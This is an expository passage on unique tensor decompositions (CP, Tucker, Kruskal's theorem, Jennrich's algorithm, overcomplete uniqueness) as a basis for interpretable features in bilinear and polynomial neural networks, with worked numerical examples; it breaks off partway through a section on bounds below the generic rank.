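# Unique tensor decompositions and canonical forms as a source of features in polynomial networks

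## Polynomial networks as tensors, and the problem of choosing a basis

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. In the usual design, each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Polynomial networks differ only in the nonlinear step, where they multiply numbers together or raise them to a power. Every output is then a polynomial in the inputs, determined by a finite list of coefficients. These coefficients can be arranged in a tensor, an array with one index for the output and one for each factor of the input.

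Mathematicians have studied tensor decompositions since the 1920s. They found that many tensors with three or more indices split into simple terms in only one way, whereas a matrix splits in infinitely many. If the terms of such a unique decomposition are good units for explaining a network, researchers don't have to choose the units themselves.

The simplest polynomial component in current use is the bilinear layer, a relative of the gated layers found in most large language models. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) cites language-modelling results in which bilinear layers beat ReLU layers and come close to SwiGLU, the gated variant that competitive models tend to use. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) gives evidence that one can fine-tune an existing 1.1-billion-parameter language model into a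 bilinear one. Bilinear layers are therefore relevant to practical language models, though most deployed models are not polynomial and the exact algebra below does not apply to them.

### What researchers want from a feature

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Its aims, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), are to evaluate, predict and control what networks do. Its usual unit of explanation is the feature, but researchers use the word loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists among its current meanings single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activations and nodes of circuits, all of which an experimenter can intervene on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction,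 and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first sense is the relevant one for weight tensors, where a feature is a direction or component of the computation that someone proposes as a unit of explanation, whether or not it matches a property of the input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a valid explanation to refer to real entities within the model, follow a causal chain step by step and yield testable predictions. The first requirement is hard to apply when two settings of the weights compute the same function. If a feature appears under one setting but not the other, comparing outputs can't show which setting the model uses, because the outputs are identical on every input. The feature then seems to be a property of the way the function is written.

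Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, raise a version of this worry about sparse autoencoders, the most popular current tool, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations. The dictionary is not a unique decomposition of the activations, so they call its entries "underdetermined" as mechanisms. They cite evidence that individual entries can differ between independently trained autoencoders even when the subspaces they occupy recur.

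Others have turned this concern into a design rule. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, want any measure of similarity between networks to be unaffected by weight changes that leave the function unchanged, whether a mechanism is implemented by one neuron or spread across many. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) searches for weight components that are faithful, minimal and simple, and that need not line up with neurons. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes that a representation invariant to weight changes that preserve the function is likely to be more interpretable, and gives some evidence that its parts interact more sparsely.

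That last step is a conjecture. Invariance alone is a weak reason to favor a description, though it seems reasonable to require it. A complete table of a network's inputs and outputs is invariant but explains nothing. Also, some coordinate systems are not arbitrary to begin with. In an ordinary network, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons generally changes what the network computes. The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis.

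### The rotation problem in a matrix

The difficulty is easiest to see in a network with no nonlinearity at all. Let the hidden vector be Bx and the output A(Bx), so that the whole network is the single matrix M = AB. For any invertible matrix G,

M = AB = (AG)(G⁻¹B),

and the pair AG, G⁻¹B is just as good a network as the pair A, B. Take

```
A = (  1  1 )     B = ( 1  0 )     G = ( 1  1 )
    ( -1  2 )         ( 1  1 )         ( 0  1 )
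```

Then

```
AG = (  1  2 )    G⁻¹B = ( 0  -1 )    M = ( 2  1 )
     ( -1  1 )           ( 1   1 )        ( 1  2 )
```

and both products give the same M. In the original network the hidden units have the values x₁ and x₁ + x₂. In the altered one they have the values −x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Someone who labelled the first hidden unit "detects x₁" would have to withdraw the label after a change that no output registers. There are infinitely many choices of G, so there are infinitely many sets of labels.

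*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with exam results. Suppose each score is the student's verbal ability times the test's verbal demand, plus the student's quantitative ability times the test's quantitative demand. The table of scores then has two hidden factors. The table alone does not determine which student has the greatest quantitative ability, because different factorisations of it give different answers.

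The standard way to choose a decomposition of M is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes M as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where σ is a number (the singular value), u is a column vector and vᵀ is a row vector. The u's must be orthogonal to one another, and so must the v's. As Janzamin and colleagues state, the result is unique when the singular values are distinct and nonzero (apart from flipping the signs of u and v together). For the M above, the singular values are 3 and 1, and the hidden quantities are, up to scale, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

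Neither of the two networks contained x₁ − x₂. If an engineer had built the network out of x₁ and x₁ + x₂, the SVD would not have recovered her design, because those two directions are not orthogonal and the SVD can only return orthogonal ones. The uniqueness depends on the analyst's assumption that features are orthogonal, and it fails when singular values coincide. For the identity matrix, every orthonormal basis is an equally good answer.

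### The weight tensor of a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer computes

y = D((Lx) * (Rx)),

where * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. L and R have one row for each of the layer's h neurons. Neuron n forms two weighted sums of the inputs, one with row n of L and one with row n of R, and multiplies them; column n of D then sets how much of that product goes to each output. (To include constant offsets, one appends a 1 to x.) Multiplying everything out gives

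yᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ,  with  Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₙ Dᵢₙ Lₙⱼ Rₙₖ.

The array T is the layer's weight tensor. Here is a case with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs:

```
L = ( 1  0 )     R = ( 0   1 )     D = ( 1   1 )
    ( 1  1 )         ( 1  -1 )         ( 2  -1 )
```

Neuron 1 computes x₁x₂ and neuron 2 computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Each neuron also has a 2 by 2 matrix of its own, the column vector made from its row of L times its row of R:

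```
N₁ = ( 0  1 )     N₂ = ( 1  -1 )
     ( 0  0 )          ( 1  -1 )
```

The tensor's eight entries form one matrix, or slice, per output. Each row of D contains the coefficients of N₁ and N₂ for one slice. The first row, (1, 1), gives N₁ + N₂ for y₁, and the second row, (2, −1), gives 2N₁ − N₂ for y₂.

```
T₁ = ( 1   0 )     T₂ = ( -1  3 )
     ( 1  -1 )          ( -1  1 )
```

At x = (2, 1), the neurons have values 2 and 3, so the outputs are 5 and 1. The slices give the same outputs: 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 and −4 + 6 − 2 + 1 = 1.

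The mixing that worked on the matrix fails here. It would replace N₁ with a combination aN₁ + bN₂ and adjust D to compensate. But a neuron's matrix is always a column times a row, and every 2 by 2 matrix of that form has determinant zero. The determinant of aN₁ + bN₂ is −ab, which is zero only when a or b is zero, so the combination must be one of the original neurons, rescaled. Any other two-neuron layer with the same T would have to draw its neurons from this same family of combinations, since T₁ and T₂ are not multiples of each other and already span the family. The layer is therefore unique, apart from reordering the neurons and moving scale factors around. This argument does not assume orthogonality, and the rows of L, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not orthogonal.

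The second output makes the decomposition unique. One slice alone is a matrix, which can be split into rank-one terms in many ways, but two slices that share the same terms in different proportions determine those terms. Janzamin and colleagues get the same effect in their example by splitting every exam into a written and an oral part.

The layer contracts both input indices of T with the same x, so its function determines only the symmetrised tensor, which is T averaged over the order of those indices. The argument above concerns T itself, so uniqueness for the symmetrised tensor has to be shown separately.

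### Terms of the trade

The *order* of a tensor is the number of its indices, so a vector has order one, a matrix has order two, and T has order three. A *rank-one term* is a tensor whose entries are products of vector entries, with one vector per index, such as dᵢlⱼrₖ. A *CP decomposition* writes a tensor as a sum of the fewest possible rank-one terms, and that number is the tensor's rank. The formula for T above is a sum of rank-one terms, one per neuron, and *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same correspondence for polynomial networks with one hidden layer. When h exceeds the rank, the neurons' terms still sum to T, but that sum is not a CP decomposition.

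A CP decomposition is *essentially unique* if the only alternatives reorder the terms or rescale the vectors within a term. These remaining ambiguities do little harm. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) illustrate them on a network with three inputs, two neurons that square their input, and two outputs. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α² changes neither the function the network computes nor the direction of the neuron's incoming weights. Kruskal's theorem, from the 1970s, gives the best-known sufficient condition for essential uniqueness.

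A *Tucker decomposition* allows more. It consists of a smaller core tensor C and one factor matrix per index:

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₚ Σ_q Σᵣ Cₚ_qᵣ Uᵢₚ Vⱼ_q Wₖᵣ.

If the core is diagonal, with equal sides, the Tucker decomposition reduces to a sum of rank-one terms. In general, every column of U may combine with every column of V and W, and the rotation problem returns, because replacing U by US, for any invertible S, and absorbing S⁻¹ into the core leaves the tensor unchanged. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl et al., 2026) concludes that the factors and core values of a Tucker decomposition are not directly interpretable. Algorithms usually require orthogonal factors, which reduces this freedom but does not always remove it.

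One inserts S and its inverse at a *bond*, an internal index that joins two tensors and is summed over. The hidden index in M = AB is a bond, and so is each link between a Tucker core and a factor. Stacked layers are also joined by bonds. If one bilinear layer feeds another, multiplying the first layer's D by G and the second layer's L and R by G⁻¹ changes both weight tensors but not the function the network computes. A network can therefore have a uniquely decomposable tensor in every layer while the bases on the bonds between layers remain undetermined. Physicists encountered this gauge freedom in tensor networks for quantum systems, and they fix it by adopting a canonical form, which is a convention for choosing the bases on the bonds.

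### Unique, stable, meaningful

A table in the survey by Tarasov and colleagues gives the strength of the CP decomposition as "unique under mild condition, hence interpretable factors". But interpretability requires more than uniqueness, which is a property of one exact tensor. Trained weights are never exact, so the decomposition must also be stable, changing little when the tensor changes slightly. Its terms must also be meaningful, which depends on what they do in the network and whether they correspond to anything a person could name or test.

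These come apart even for matrices. Consider

```
( 1.001  0 )     and     ( 1      0.001 )
( 0      1 )             ( 0.001  1     )
```

The two matrices differ by at most 0.001 in every entry. Both have distinct singular values, so each has a unique SVD. The singular vectors of the first lie along the axes, and those of the second lie at 45 degrees to them. An analyst who relied on uniqueness alone would report two different sets of features for practically the same matrix. With tensors, a further difficulty is that a best approximation with a fixed number of rank-one terms may not exist when that number is two or more. Tarasov and colleagues note that this happens on a set of tensors of positive volume.

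Meaning is harder to establish. Hu and colleagues separate information that a network represents from information that later computation uses. Terms taken from the weights are parts of the computation by construction, but they can still have little effect in practice, because two large terms can nearly cancel on every realistic input and a term can concern inputs that never occur. Researchers also disagree about whether to look for single directions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) argues for moving from isolated interpretable bases to structures composed of several parts.

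A theorem can settle uniqueness for a whole class of networks. Usevich and colleagues report that their small squaring network has a unique representation whenever the outgoing weight matrix is invertible and the incoming one has full row rank. These conditions hold for all weights except a set of measure zero, which includes cases such as two neurons with collinear incoming weights. Training could still lead to these exceptions, because it does not pick weights at random. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape* cites singular learning theory, a statistical theory of singular models, for the view that networks are biased towards degenerate parameters. Such a bias would push training towards the exceptions.

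A sensitivity analysis bounds how much the terms of a particular tensor can change when its entries change slightly. The result is usually summarized by a condition number, the largest factor by which a small change in the tensor is magnified in its terms. This analysis can reveal cases like the pair of matrices above, but it is valid only for small changes and doesn't show whether the terms mean anything.

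Only experiments on trained networks can show what training produces. One can train the same architecture several times and compare the results, as Pearce and colleagues did for eigenvector features of digit classifiers, or delete a term and measure how much worse the network performs. The results are only known to hold for the tasks, network sizes and random seeds tested. They also cannot establish uniqueness, because an algorithm that returns the same answer in ten runs may be biased towards that answer and miss others that fit equally well.

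## Kruskal's theorem on the uniqueness of rank-one terms

The two-neuron layer in the previous section had a unique decomposition because no true mixture of its neurons' matrices had determinant zero. That test is suited to two neurons and 2 by 2 matrices, while Kruskal's theorem, published in 1977, covers any number of terms in any dimensions. To apply it, one checks a condition on the vectors of a single known decomposition, without searching for others. *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition* (Rhodes, 2013) traces the theorem to a statistical model from psychometrics with hidden classes.

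Suppose a tensor T is a sum of r rank-one terms, where term i is the outer product of the vectors aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ. The factor matrices A, B and C have these vectors, respectively, as their i-th columns. For a bilinear layer with the output index last, there is one term per neuron, and A = Lᵀ, B = Rᵀ and C = D.

### Rank and k-rank

A matrix has rank 3 if some set of three columns is linearly independent and no larger set is. The k-rank is stricter: it is the largest k such that *every* set of k columns is linearly independent. Compare

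```
A = ( 1  0  0  1 )     B = ( 1  0  0  1 )
    ( 0  1  0  1 )         ( 0  1  0  1 )
    ( 0  0  1  0 )         ( 0  0  1  1 )
```

Both matrices have rank 3. In A, the fourth column is the sum of the first two, so those three columns are linearly dependent. No two columns are parallel, so the k-rank of A is 2. In B, any three columns are linearly independent, so the k-rank is 3. If the fourth column of A were (2, 0, 0), parallel to the first, the k-rank would drop to 1 while the rank stayed at 3.

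A single linear dependence among a few columns lowers the k-rank, however many other columns the matrix has. Random matrices have no such dependences, and their k-rank equals their rank. Changing the last entry of A from 0 to 0.001 raises the k-rank from 2 to 3, so the k-rank does not indicate how stable the terms are under noise.

### The theorem and two small tensors

Write k_A, k_B and k_C for the k-ranks of the three factor matrices. Kruskal's theorem states that if

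k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2,

then T has rank r and its decomposition into r rank-one terms is essentially unique. The inequality therefore rules out shorter decompositions as well as different ones of the same length. For a tensor with d indices, where d is at least three, the k-ranks of the d factor matrices must sum to at least 2r + d − 1. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, credit Kruskal with the case of three factors over the real numbers, Sidiropoulos and Bro with the extension to more factors, and Rhodes with the extension to arbitrary fields. If one puts d = 2 into the formula, the bound becomes 2r + 1. Two k-ranks can never reach it, since neither exceeds r, which fits the fact that matrices can be rotated freely.

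Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and write e₁e₁e₁ for the rank-one tensor made from three copies of e₁. Each factor matrix of the tensor e₁e₁e₁ + e₂e₂e₂ is the 2 by 2 identity, which has k-rank 2. The k-ranks sum to 6, exactly the 2r + 2 that the theorem requires for r = 2 terms, so this is the only way to write the tensor as a sum of two rank-one terms, up to their order. Jacobsson (2025) deduces in *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* that invertible matrices applied to the three indices leave this tensor unchanged only if they permute the two basis vectors and rescale them by factors that multiply to 1 in each term.

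If both terms instead have the same third vector c, the tensor is e₁e₁c + e₂e₂c. Its k-ranks are 2, 2 and 1, because the two columns of C are identical. They sum to 5, one less than the 6 that Kruskal's condition requires for two terms. Each slice along the third mode is a multiple of the identity matrix, which equals q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ for every orthonormal pair q₁, q₂. So q₁q₁c + q₂q₂c is the same tensor for any such pair, for example q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and q₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). As a bilinear layer, the tensor computes c times x₁² + x₂², the squared length of the input, which does not change when the input is rotated.

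Part of the decomposition is still fixed here, because every two-term version uses c in both terms. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) treats the uniqueness of one factor matrix as a separate property, which can hold even when the decomposition as a whole is not unique. An analyst of such a layer could trust the output direction but not the input directions.

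The theorem also allows more terms than dimensions. If all three indices have dimension n and all k-ranks equal n, the inequality permits r up to 3n/2 − 1, as Landsberg (2009) points out in *Kruskal's Theorem*. For example, n = 4 allows five terms, because 4 + 4 + 4 = 2·5 + 2.

### Independent factors and Jennrich's algorithm

An older result applies when A and B both have linearly independent columns and no two columns of C are parallel. Its proof is short and also gives a way to compute the terms.

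Choose a vector f of weights and add up the slices of T with those weights. Each term contributes its matrix aᵢbᵢᵀ, multiplied by the number pᵢ = f · cᵢ, so the result is

M = A diag(p) Bᵀ.

A second vector of weights g gives N = A diag(q) Bᵀ, with qᵢ = g · cᵢ. If A and B are square and invertible, and no pᵢ is zero, then

N M⁻¹ = A diag(qᵢ/pᵢ) A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of N M⁻¹, with eigenvalues qᵢ/pᵢ. We can compute N M⁻¹ from T without knowing the decomposition.

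The layer from the previous section shows this at work. Its slices were

```
T₁ = ( 1   0 )     T₂ = ( -1  3 )
     ( 1  -1 )          ( -1  1 )
```

T₁ happens to be its own inverse, so

```
T₂T₁⁻¹ = ( 2  -3 )
         ( 0  -1 )
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 2 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively, which are the two rows of L. The transpose of T₁⁻¹T₂ has the same eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors (0, 1) and (1, −1) are the rows of R. A row of L and a row of R belong together if they have the same eigenvalue. The output weights then follow from a set of linear equations. The eigenvalues match the ratios 2/1 and −1/1 of the entries in D's columns, (1, 2) and (1, −1).

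In general one takes random combinations of slices, since a particular slice may lack a term. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) describes a variant for rectangular matrices that uses a generalised inverse in place of M⁻¹. In this variant, the paired eigenvalues are reciprocals of each other. The paper notes that the r nonzero eigenvalues are distinct with high probability over the random weights, so the pairing is unambiguous.

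*Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) notes that the proof that this algorithm works also proves uniqueness. Any other decomposition with r terms must diagonalise the same matrix N M⁻¹, and eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are unique up to scale. Two eigenvalues coincide for every choice of weights only if the corresponding columns of C are parallel. The conditions of this older theorem are therefore that the k-ranks are r, r and at least 2. These sum to at least 2r + 2, so the theorem is a boundary case of Kruskal's inequality.

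Rhodes proves a lemma for the case where columns of C are parallel. Terms that share a direction in C also share an eigenspace. The tensor still determines the span of their a-vectors and the span of their b-vectors, but the individual vectors can change within those spans. In e₁e₁c + e₂e₂c, the shared eigenspace is the whole plane. In a larger tensor, it might be one plane among many well-determined terms, so uniqueness can fail for only some of the terms.

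The procedure is usually called Jennrich's algorithm. Harshman, who published the uniqueness result in 1970, attributed it to Jennrich, but *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) points out that the algorithm Harshman credited to him does not use simultaneous diagonalisation. Rhodes says researchers have rediscovered the basic idea many times. The procedure's main limitation is that A and B must each have r independent columns, so the number of terms cannot exceed the dimension of either index.

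### Why the inequality is enough

Kruskal's theorem does not require invertible factors. Landsberg counts sixteen pages in the original proof and shortens it to two, mostly by avoiding coordinates. Both versions use a permutation lemma, which compares two sets of r directions by counting how many from each set lie in each hyperplane. If every hyperplane that contains enough directions of the second set contains at least as many of the first, the two sets are the same. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) give a more geometric proof in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, which is easier to follow on an example.

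Take five terms in four dimensions, with all k-ranks equal to 4. Weighting the slices by a vector f again gives a matrix,

T_f = (f · c₁) a₁b₁ᵀ + … + (f · c₅) a₅b₅ᵀ.

The rank of T_f depends on how many of its coefficients are nonzero. If four or fewer are nonzero, the a-vectors in those terms are independent and so are the b-vectors, so the rank equals the number of nonzero terms. If all five are nonzero, the first four terms have rank 4 and the fifth can lower that by at most one, so the rank is at least 3. T_f therefore has rank 2 or less only when at most two terms are nonzero, that is, when f is orthogonal to at least three of the c-vectors.

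Any three of the c-vectors are independent, so the vectors f orthogonal to all three form a line. The ten ways to choose three of the five c-vectors give ten distinct lines. The combined slice has rank 2 or less exactly when its weight vector f lies on one of these lines. This condition depends only on T, so every decomposition of T gives the same ten lines.

The remaining step is to recover the directions of the vectors from the lines. Each line is orthogonal to a three-dimensional space spanned by three c-vectors, so T determines all ten of these spaces. When three of the spaces meet in a plane, two c-vectors span that plane. When four such planes meet in a line, that line gives the direction of one c-vector. Any other decomposition with five terms produces the same spaces, and so the same planes and the same five directions. The same argument for the other two indices fixes the directions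 of the a-vectors and b-vectors.

Another decomposition could still pair the known directions differently, for example a₁ with b₂. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz exclude this by choosing an f that removes all but a few terms and comparing the ranks of the two resulting expressions. Only the scale factors remain, and they must also agree.

For general k-ranks, the proof uses combined slices of rank at most m = r − k_C + 1. Counting surviving terms is reliable up to that rank if r + m ≤ k_A + k_B − 1, and substituting for m gives Kruskal's inequality. Ordinary rank would not be enough here because the vector f can remove any subset of terms, so the vectors in whichever subset survives must be independent.

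The same method yields a result about approximation. Some tensors of rank r are limits of tensors with fewer terms, which is one reason a best approximation may not exist. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that a tensor of rank r cannot be such a limit if the k-ranks sum to at least 2r + 1, one less than Kruskal requires. For the tensor e₁e₁c + e₂e₂c, the k-ranks sum to 5, which meets this bound but not Kruskal's. This tensor is not a limit of tensors with one term, but it can be written as a sum of two terms in more than one way.

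### What uniqueness requires, and how sharp the bound is

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a tensor that fails it may still have a unique decomposition. However, a decomposition with r ≥ 2 terms can be unique only if every factor matrix has k-rank at least 2. Otherwise two terms share a direction in one index, as in e₁e₁c + e₂e₂c. Their sum is that direction times a matrix in the other two indices, which can be decomposed in other ways by rotating the vectors. This holds no matter how many other terms the tensor has, as Landsberg illustrates with a sum of r terms in which only the first two share a vector.

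The matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ must also be linearly independent, and so must the matrices formed from each of the other two pairs of factors. If the aᵢbᵢᵀ were dependent, we could write one as a linear combination of the others and absorb its term into their c-vectors. The decomposition would then have one fewer term, so the original would not have been minimal.

These requirements do not add up to uniqueness. Consider three terms with

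```
A = B = ( 1  0  1 )     C = ( 1  0  0 )
        ( 0  1  1 )         ( 0  1  0 )
                            ( 0  0  1 )
```

The factors have k-ranks 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7, but Kruskal's theorem requires at least 8. As a layer, this decomposition computes x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)². These three squares span all quadratic forms in two variables, and so do the squares of any other three pairwise non-parallel combinations of x₁ and x₂. The layer could therefore compute (x₁ − x₂)², (x₁ + 2x₂)² and (3x₁ + x₂)² instead, and adjusting the output weights would give the same function. The tensor has infinitely many decompositions, even though no factor has parallel columns.

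For two or three terms, Kruskal's condition is necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness. Domanov and De Lathauwer cite a proof, which also covers four terms if each factor's k-rank equals its rank. Outside these cases, a decomposition can be unique without meeting the condition.

Lovitz and Petrov explain in what sense the inequality is nevertheless sharp. Derksen constructed examples, for any number of factors, in which the k-ranks sum to exactly one less than the theorem requires and the decomposition is not unique. A theorem that uses only the k-ranks and the number of terms therefore cannot have a weaker inequality. Proving uniqueness for more tensors requires more information about the vectors.

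### Criteria that use more than k-ranks

The matrices A and B from the start of this section, with the 4 by 4 identity as C, are the factors of a four-term tensor. Their k-ranks are 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 9, but Kruskal's condition requires 10. The sum falls short only because three columns of A happen to be dependent.

When C has independent columns, as it does here, there is an exact criterion. The decomposition is unique if and only if the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ have no combination of rank one apart from multiples of the matrices themselves. This is what the determinant test established for the two-neuron layer. In the present case a general combination, with coefficients d₁ to d₄, is

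```
( d₁+d₄   d₄      d₄ )
( d₄      d₂+d₄   d₄ )
( 0       0       d₃ )
```

A matrix has rank one or less when all its 2 by 2 determinants are zero. The first two rows give d₁d₄ = 0 and d₂d₄ = 0, and the last column gives d₃d₄ = 0. If d₄ is not zero, the other three coefficients must be zero. If d₄ is zero, the matrix is diagonal and can have only one nonzero entry. In both cases only one term remains, so the decomposition is unique even though Kruskal's condition fails.

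For larger tensors, solving such quadratic equations directly is hard. Domanov and De Lathauwer use compound matrices, which list the determinants of all of a matrix's square submatrices of a given size. The equations for rank one involve only products dᵢdⱼ, so treating each product as an independent unknown makes them linear. If these linear equations have only the zero solution, the decomposition is unique. The test case has nine linear equations in six unknowns, so a computer can check whether zero is the only solution by finding the rank of a 9 by 6 matrix. This linear test requires slightly more than the exact criterion but less than Kruskal's condition.

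If none of the three factors has independent columns, the test with 2 by 2 determinants is not enough. In the second part of their work, Domanov and De Lathauwer use larger determinants, whose size grows with the difference between the number of terms and the rank of a factor. They first prove that one factor matrix is unique and then find conditions under which the other two are also unique. They also note that Kruskal proved stronger versions of his theorem, which combine ranks with k-ranks and are much less well known.

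Lovitz and Petrov's condition uses ordinary ranks, but applies them to every subset S of two or more terms. The rank of a factor on S is the rank of its columns that belong to S. With three factors, the three ranks on S must sum to at least 2|S| + 2, where |S| is the number of terms in S; with d factors, the bound is 2|S| + d − 1. Kruskal's condition implies all of these inequalities, but the four-term example satisfies them without satisfying Kruskal's condition. Its ranks sum to 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 on all four terms, at least 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 on any three, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 on any two, and the required sums are 10, 8 and 6. The dependent triple in A affects the rank only on subsets that contain it, whereas it lowers the k-rank of the whole matrix.

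The proof also differs from Kruskal's. Suppose two decompositions of T have at most r terms each. The terms of the first and the negatives of the terms of the second together form a list that sums to zero. Lovitz and Petrov prove a splitting theorem, which says that if a list of rank-one tensors is short compared with the ranks of its factors, it separates into two groups whose spans have only zero in common. Each group must then sum to zero by itself. Repeated splitting leaves groups that each contain one term from the first decomposition and the negative of one from the second, so those two terms must be equal. The splitting theorem avoids the need for k-ranks above some threshold. According to Lovitz and Petrov, the extensions by Domanov, De Lathauwer and Sørensen all still have this requirement because they depend on Kruskal's permutation lemma.

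With four or more indices, one can also treat several indices as one. For a tensor with six indices of dimension 4, Kruskal's theorem applied directly allows at most nine terms. Merging the indices in pairs gives three factors whose columns have sixteen entries. Their k-ranks can be as high as 16, in which case the three-factor theorem allows up to 23 terms. The subset condition can also be applied to merged indices, and the grouping can differ between subsets.

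Computing a k-rank is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) shows that the subset condition can be verified in polynomial time, even though a layer with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets. The subset condition is therefore both more general than Kruskal's condition and easier to test, although Lovitz and Petrov had judged the two about equally hard to check.

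Sivan's preprint also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the terms of any tensor satisfying either condition. This answers an old question for which Bhaskara and colleagues had offered a 100-dollar prize. Like Jennrich's algorithm, it separates the terms by their eigenvalues, but it needs a more elaborate construction to produce a matrix in which each term has a two-dimensional eigenspace. The algorithm assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, so its guarantee does not extend to a tensor known only approximately. For a trained layer, the verification step is more useful, because the weights already supply a candidate decomposition of the weight tensor and one can test directly whether it is the only one.

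## Uniqueness when there are more terms than dimensions

For a tensor with three indices of dimension n, Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to about 3n/2 terms, but a network may use far more directions. An n-dimensional space has at most n linearly independent directions, but it can contain any number of directions with no two parallel. Many interpretability researchers suspect that networks store features along such directions, and they call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

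For example, three features can share a plane if each has a unit vector at 120 degrees to the other two. When one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto the three vectors gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the correct feature. When two features are active together, both with strength 1, their projections are 1/2 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

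An orthogonal method such as the SVD can return at most two directions in that plane, so it can't find all three features. Jennrich's algorithm fails too, because it requires linearly independent vectors in two of the factors. It would also fail on many trained layers, since the hidden layers of language models are usually several times wider than their input. The neurons' terms can serve as features in such a layer only if they are unique even though the decomposition is overcomplete.

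### Almost all tensors, or this one

Most results about overcomplete tensors concern generic uniqueness. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) calls the decomposition generically unique, for a given format and number of terms, if the factor matrices A, B and C whose decomposition is not unique form a set of measure zero. If all the entries are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, the decomposition is then unique with probability one. Checking a generic condition usually means comparing the number of terms with a bound that depends only on the dimensions, whereas Kruskal's condition applies to one given tensor and requires a test on its vectors.

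A particular trained layer can have a non-unique decomposition even when uniqueness is generic for layers of its size. For example, uniqueness is generic for layers with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 20 neurons. But if three of the neurons respond only to x₁ and x₂, their rows of L and R all lie in one plane. As with the three squares in the previous section, one can then replace these neurons with three others and adjust the output weights so that the layer computes the same function, whatever the remaining 17 neurons do. Neurons that process related inputs might well share a small subspace like this.

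Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014) note in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* that an arbitrarily small generic change removes such exceptions, making the decomposition unique while keeping the number of terms the same. For example, adding random noise of one part in a billion to the weights of the three neurons would almost surely make the decomposition unique. Uniqueness gained in this way is a weak reason to trust the terms, because the layer would behave as before.

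### Counting parameters

Comparing the number of parameters in a decomposition with the number of entries in the tensor limits how many terms a unique decomposition can have. A rank-one term in an n by n by n tensor consists of three vectors with n entries each. The vectors can be rescaled in two independent ways without changing the term, so it has 3n − 2 free parameters. A sum of r terms has r(3n − 2) parameters, and the tensor has n³ entries.

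For n = 10, each term has 28 parameters and the tensor has 1,000 entries. Thirty-five terms have 980 parameters, too few to produce every tensor. Thirty-six terms have 1,008, so every tensor they produce has a family of decompositions with at least eight free parameters. A generic complex tensor of this size needs 36 terms, a number called the generic rank. Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to 14 terms. Between 15 and 35 terms, uniqueness is possible, but the parameter count does not prove it, because two different sets of parameters can still give the same tensor.

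When n³/(3n − 2) is a whole number, the decomposition may still be unique at the generic rank. It is unique for the two-neuron layer in the first section, whose tensor has eight entries and two terms with four parameters each.

The generic rank can also be higher than the parameter count suggests. Four terms have 28 parameters and a 3 by 3 by 3 tensor has only 27 entries, but four terms can't produce a generic tensor of that size. The section on algorithms below explains why.

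### What mathematicians have proved below the generic rank

Mathematicians have closed most of the gap between 14 and 35 terms. When all dimensions equal n, the conditions of Domanov and De Lathauwer reach 2n − 1 − √n terms, which is 15 for n = 10. Another bound they list gives 16. An argument going back to Strassen gives n³/(3n − 2) − n terms over the complex numbers, which is 25 for n = 10.

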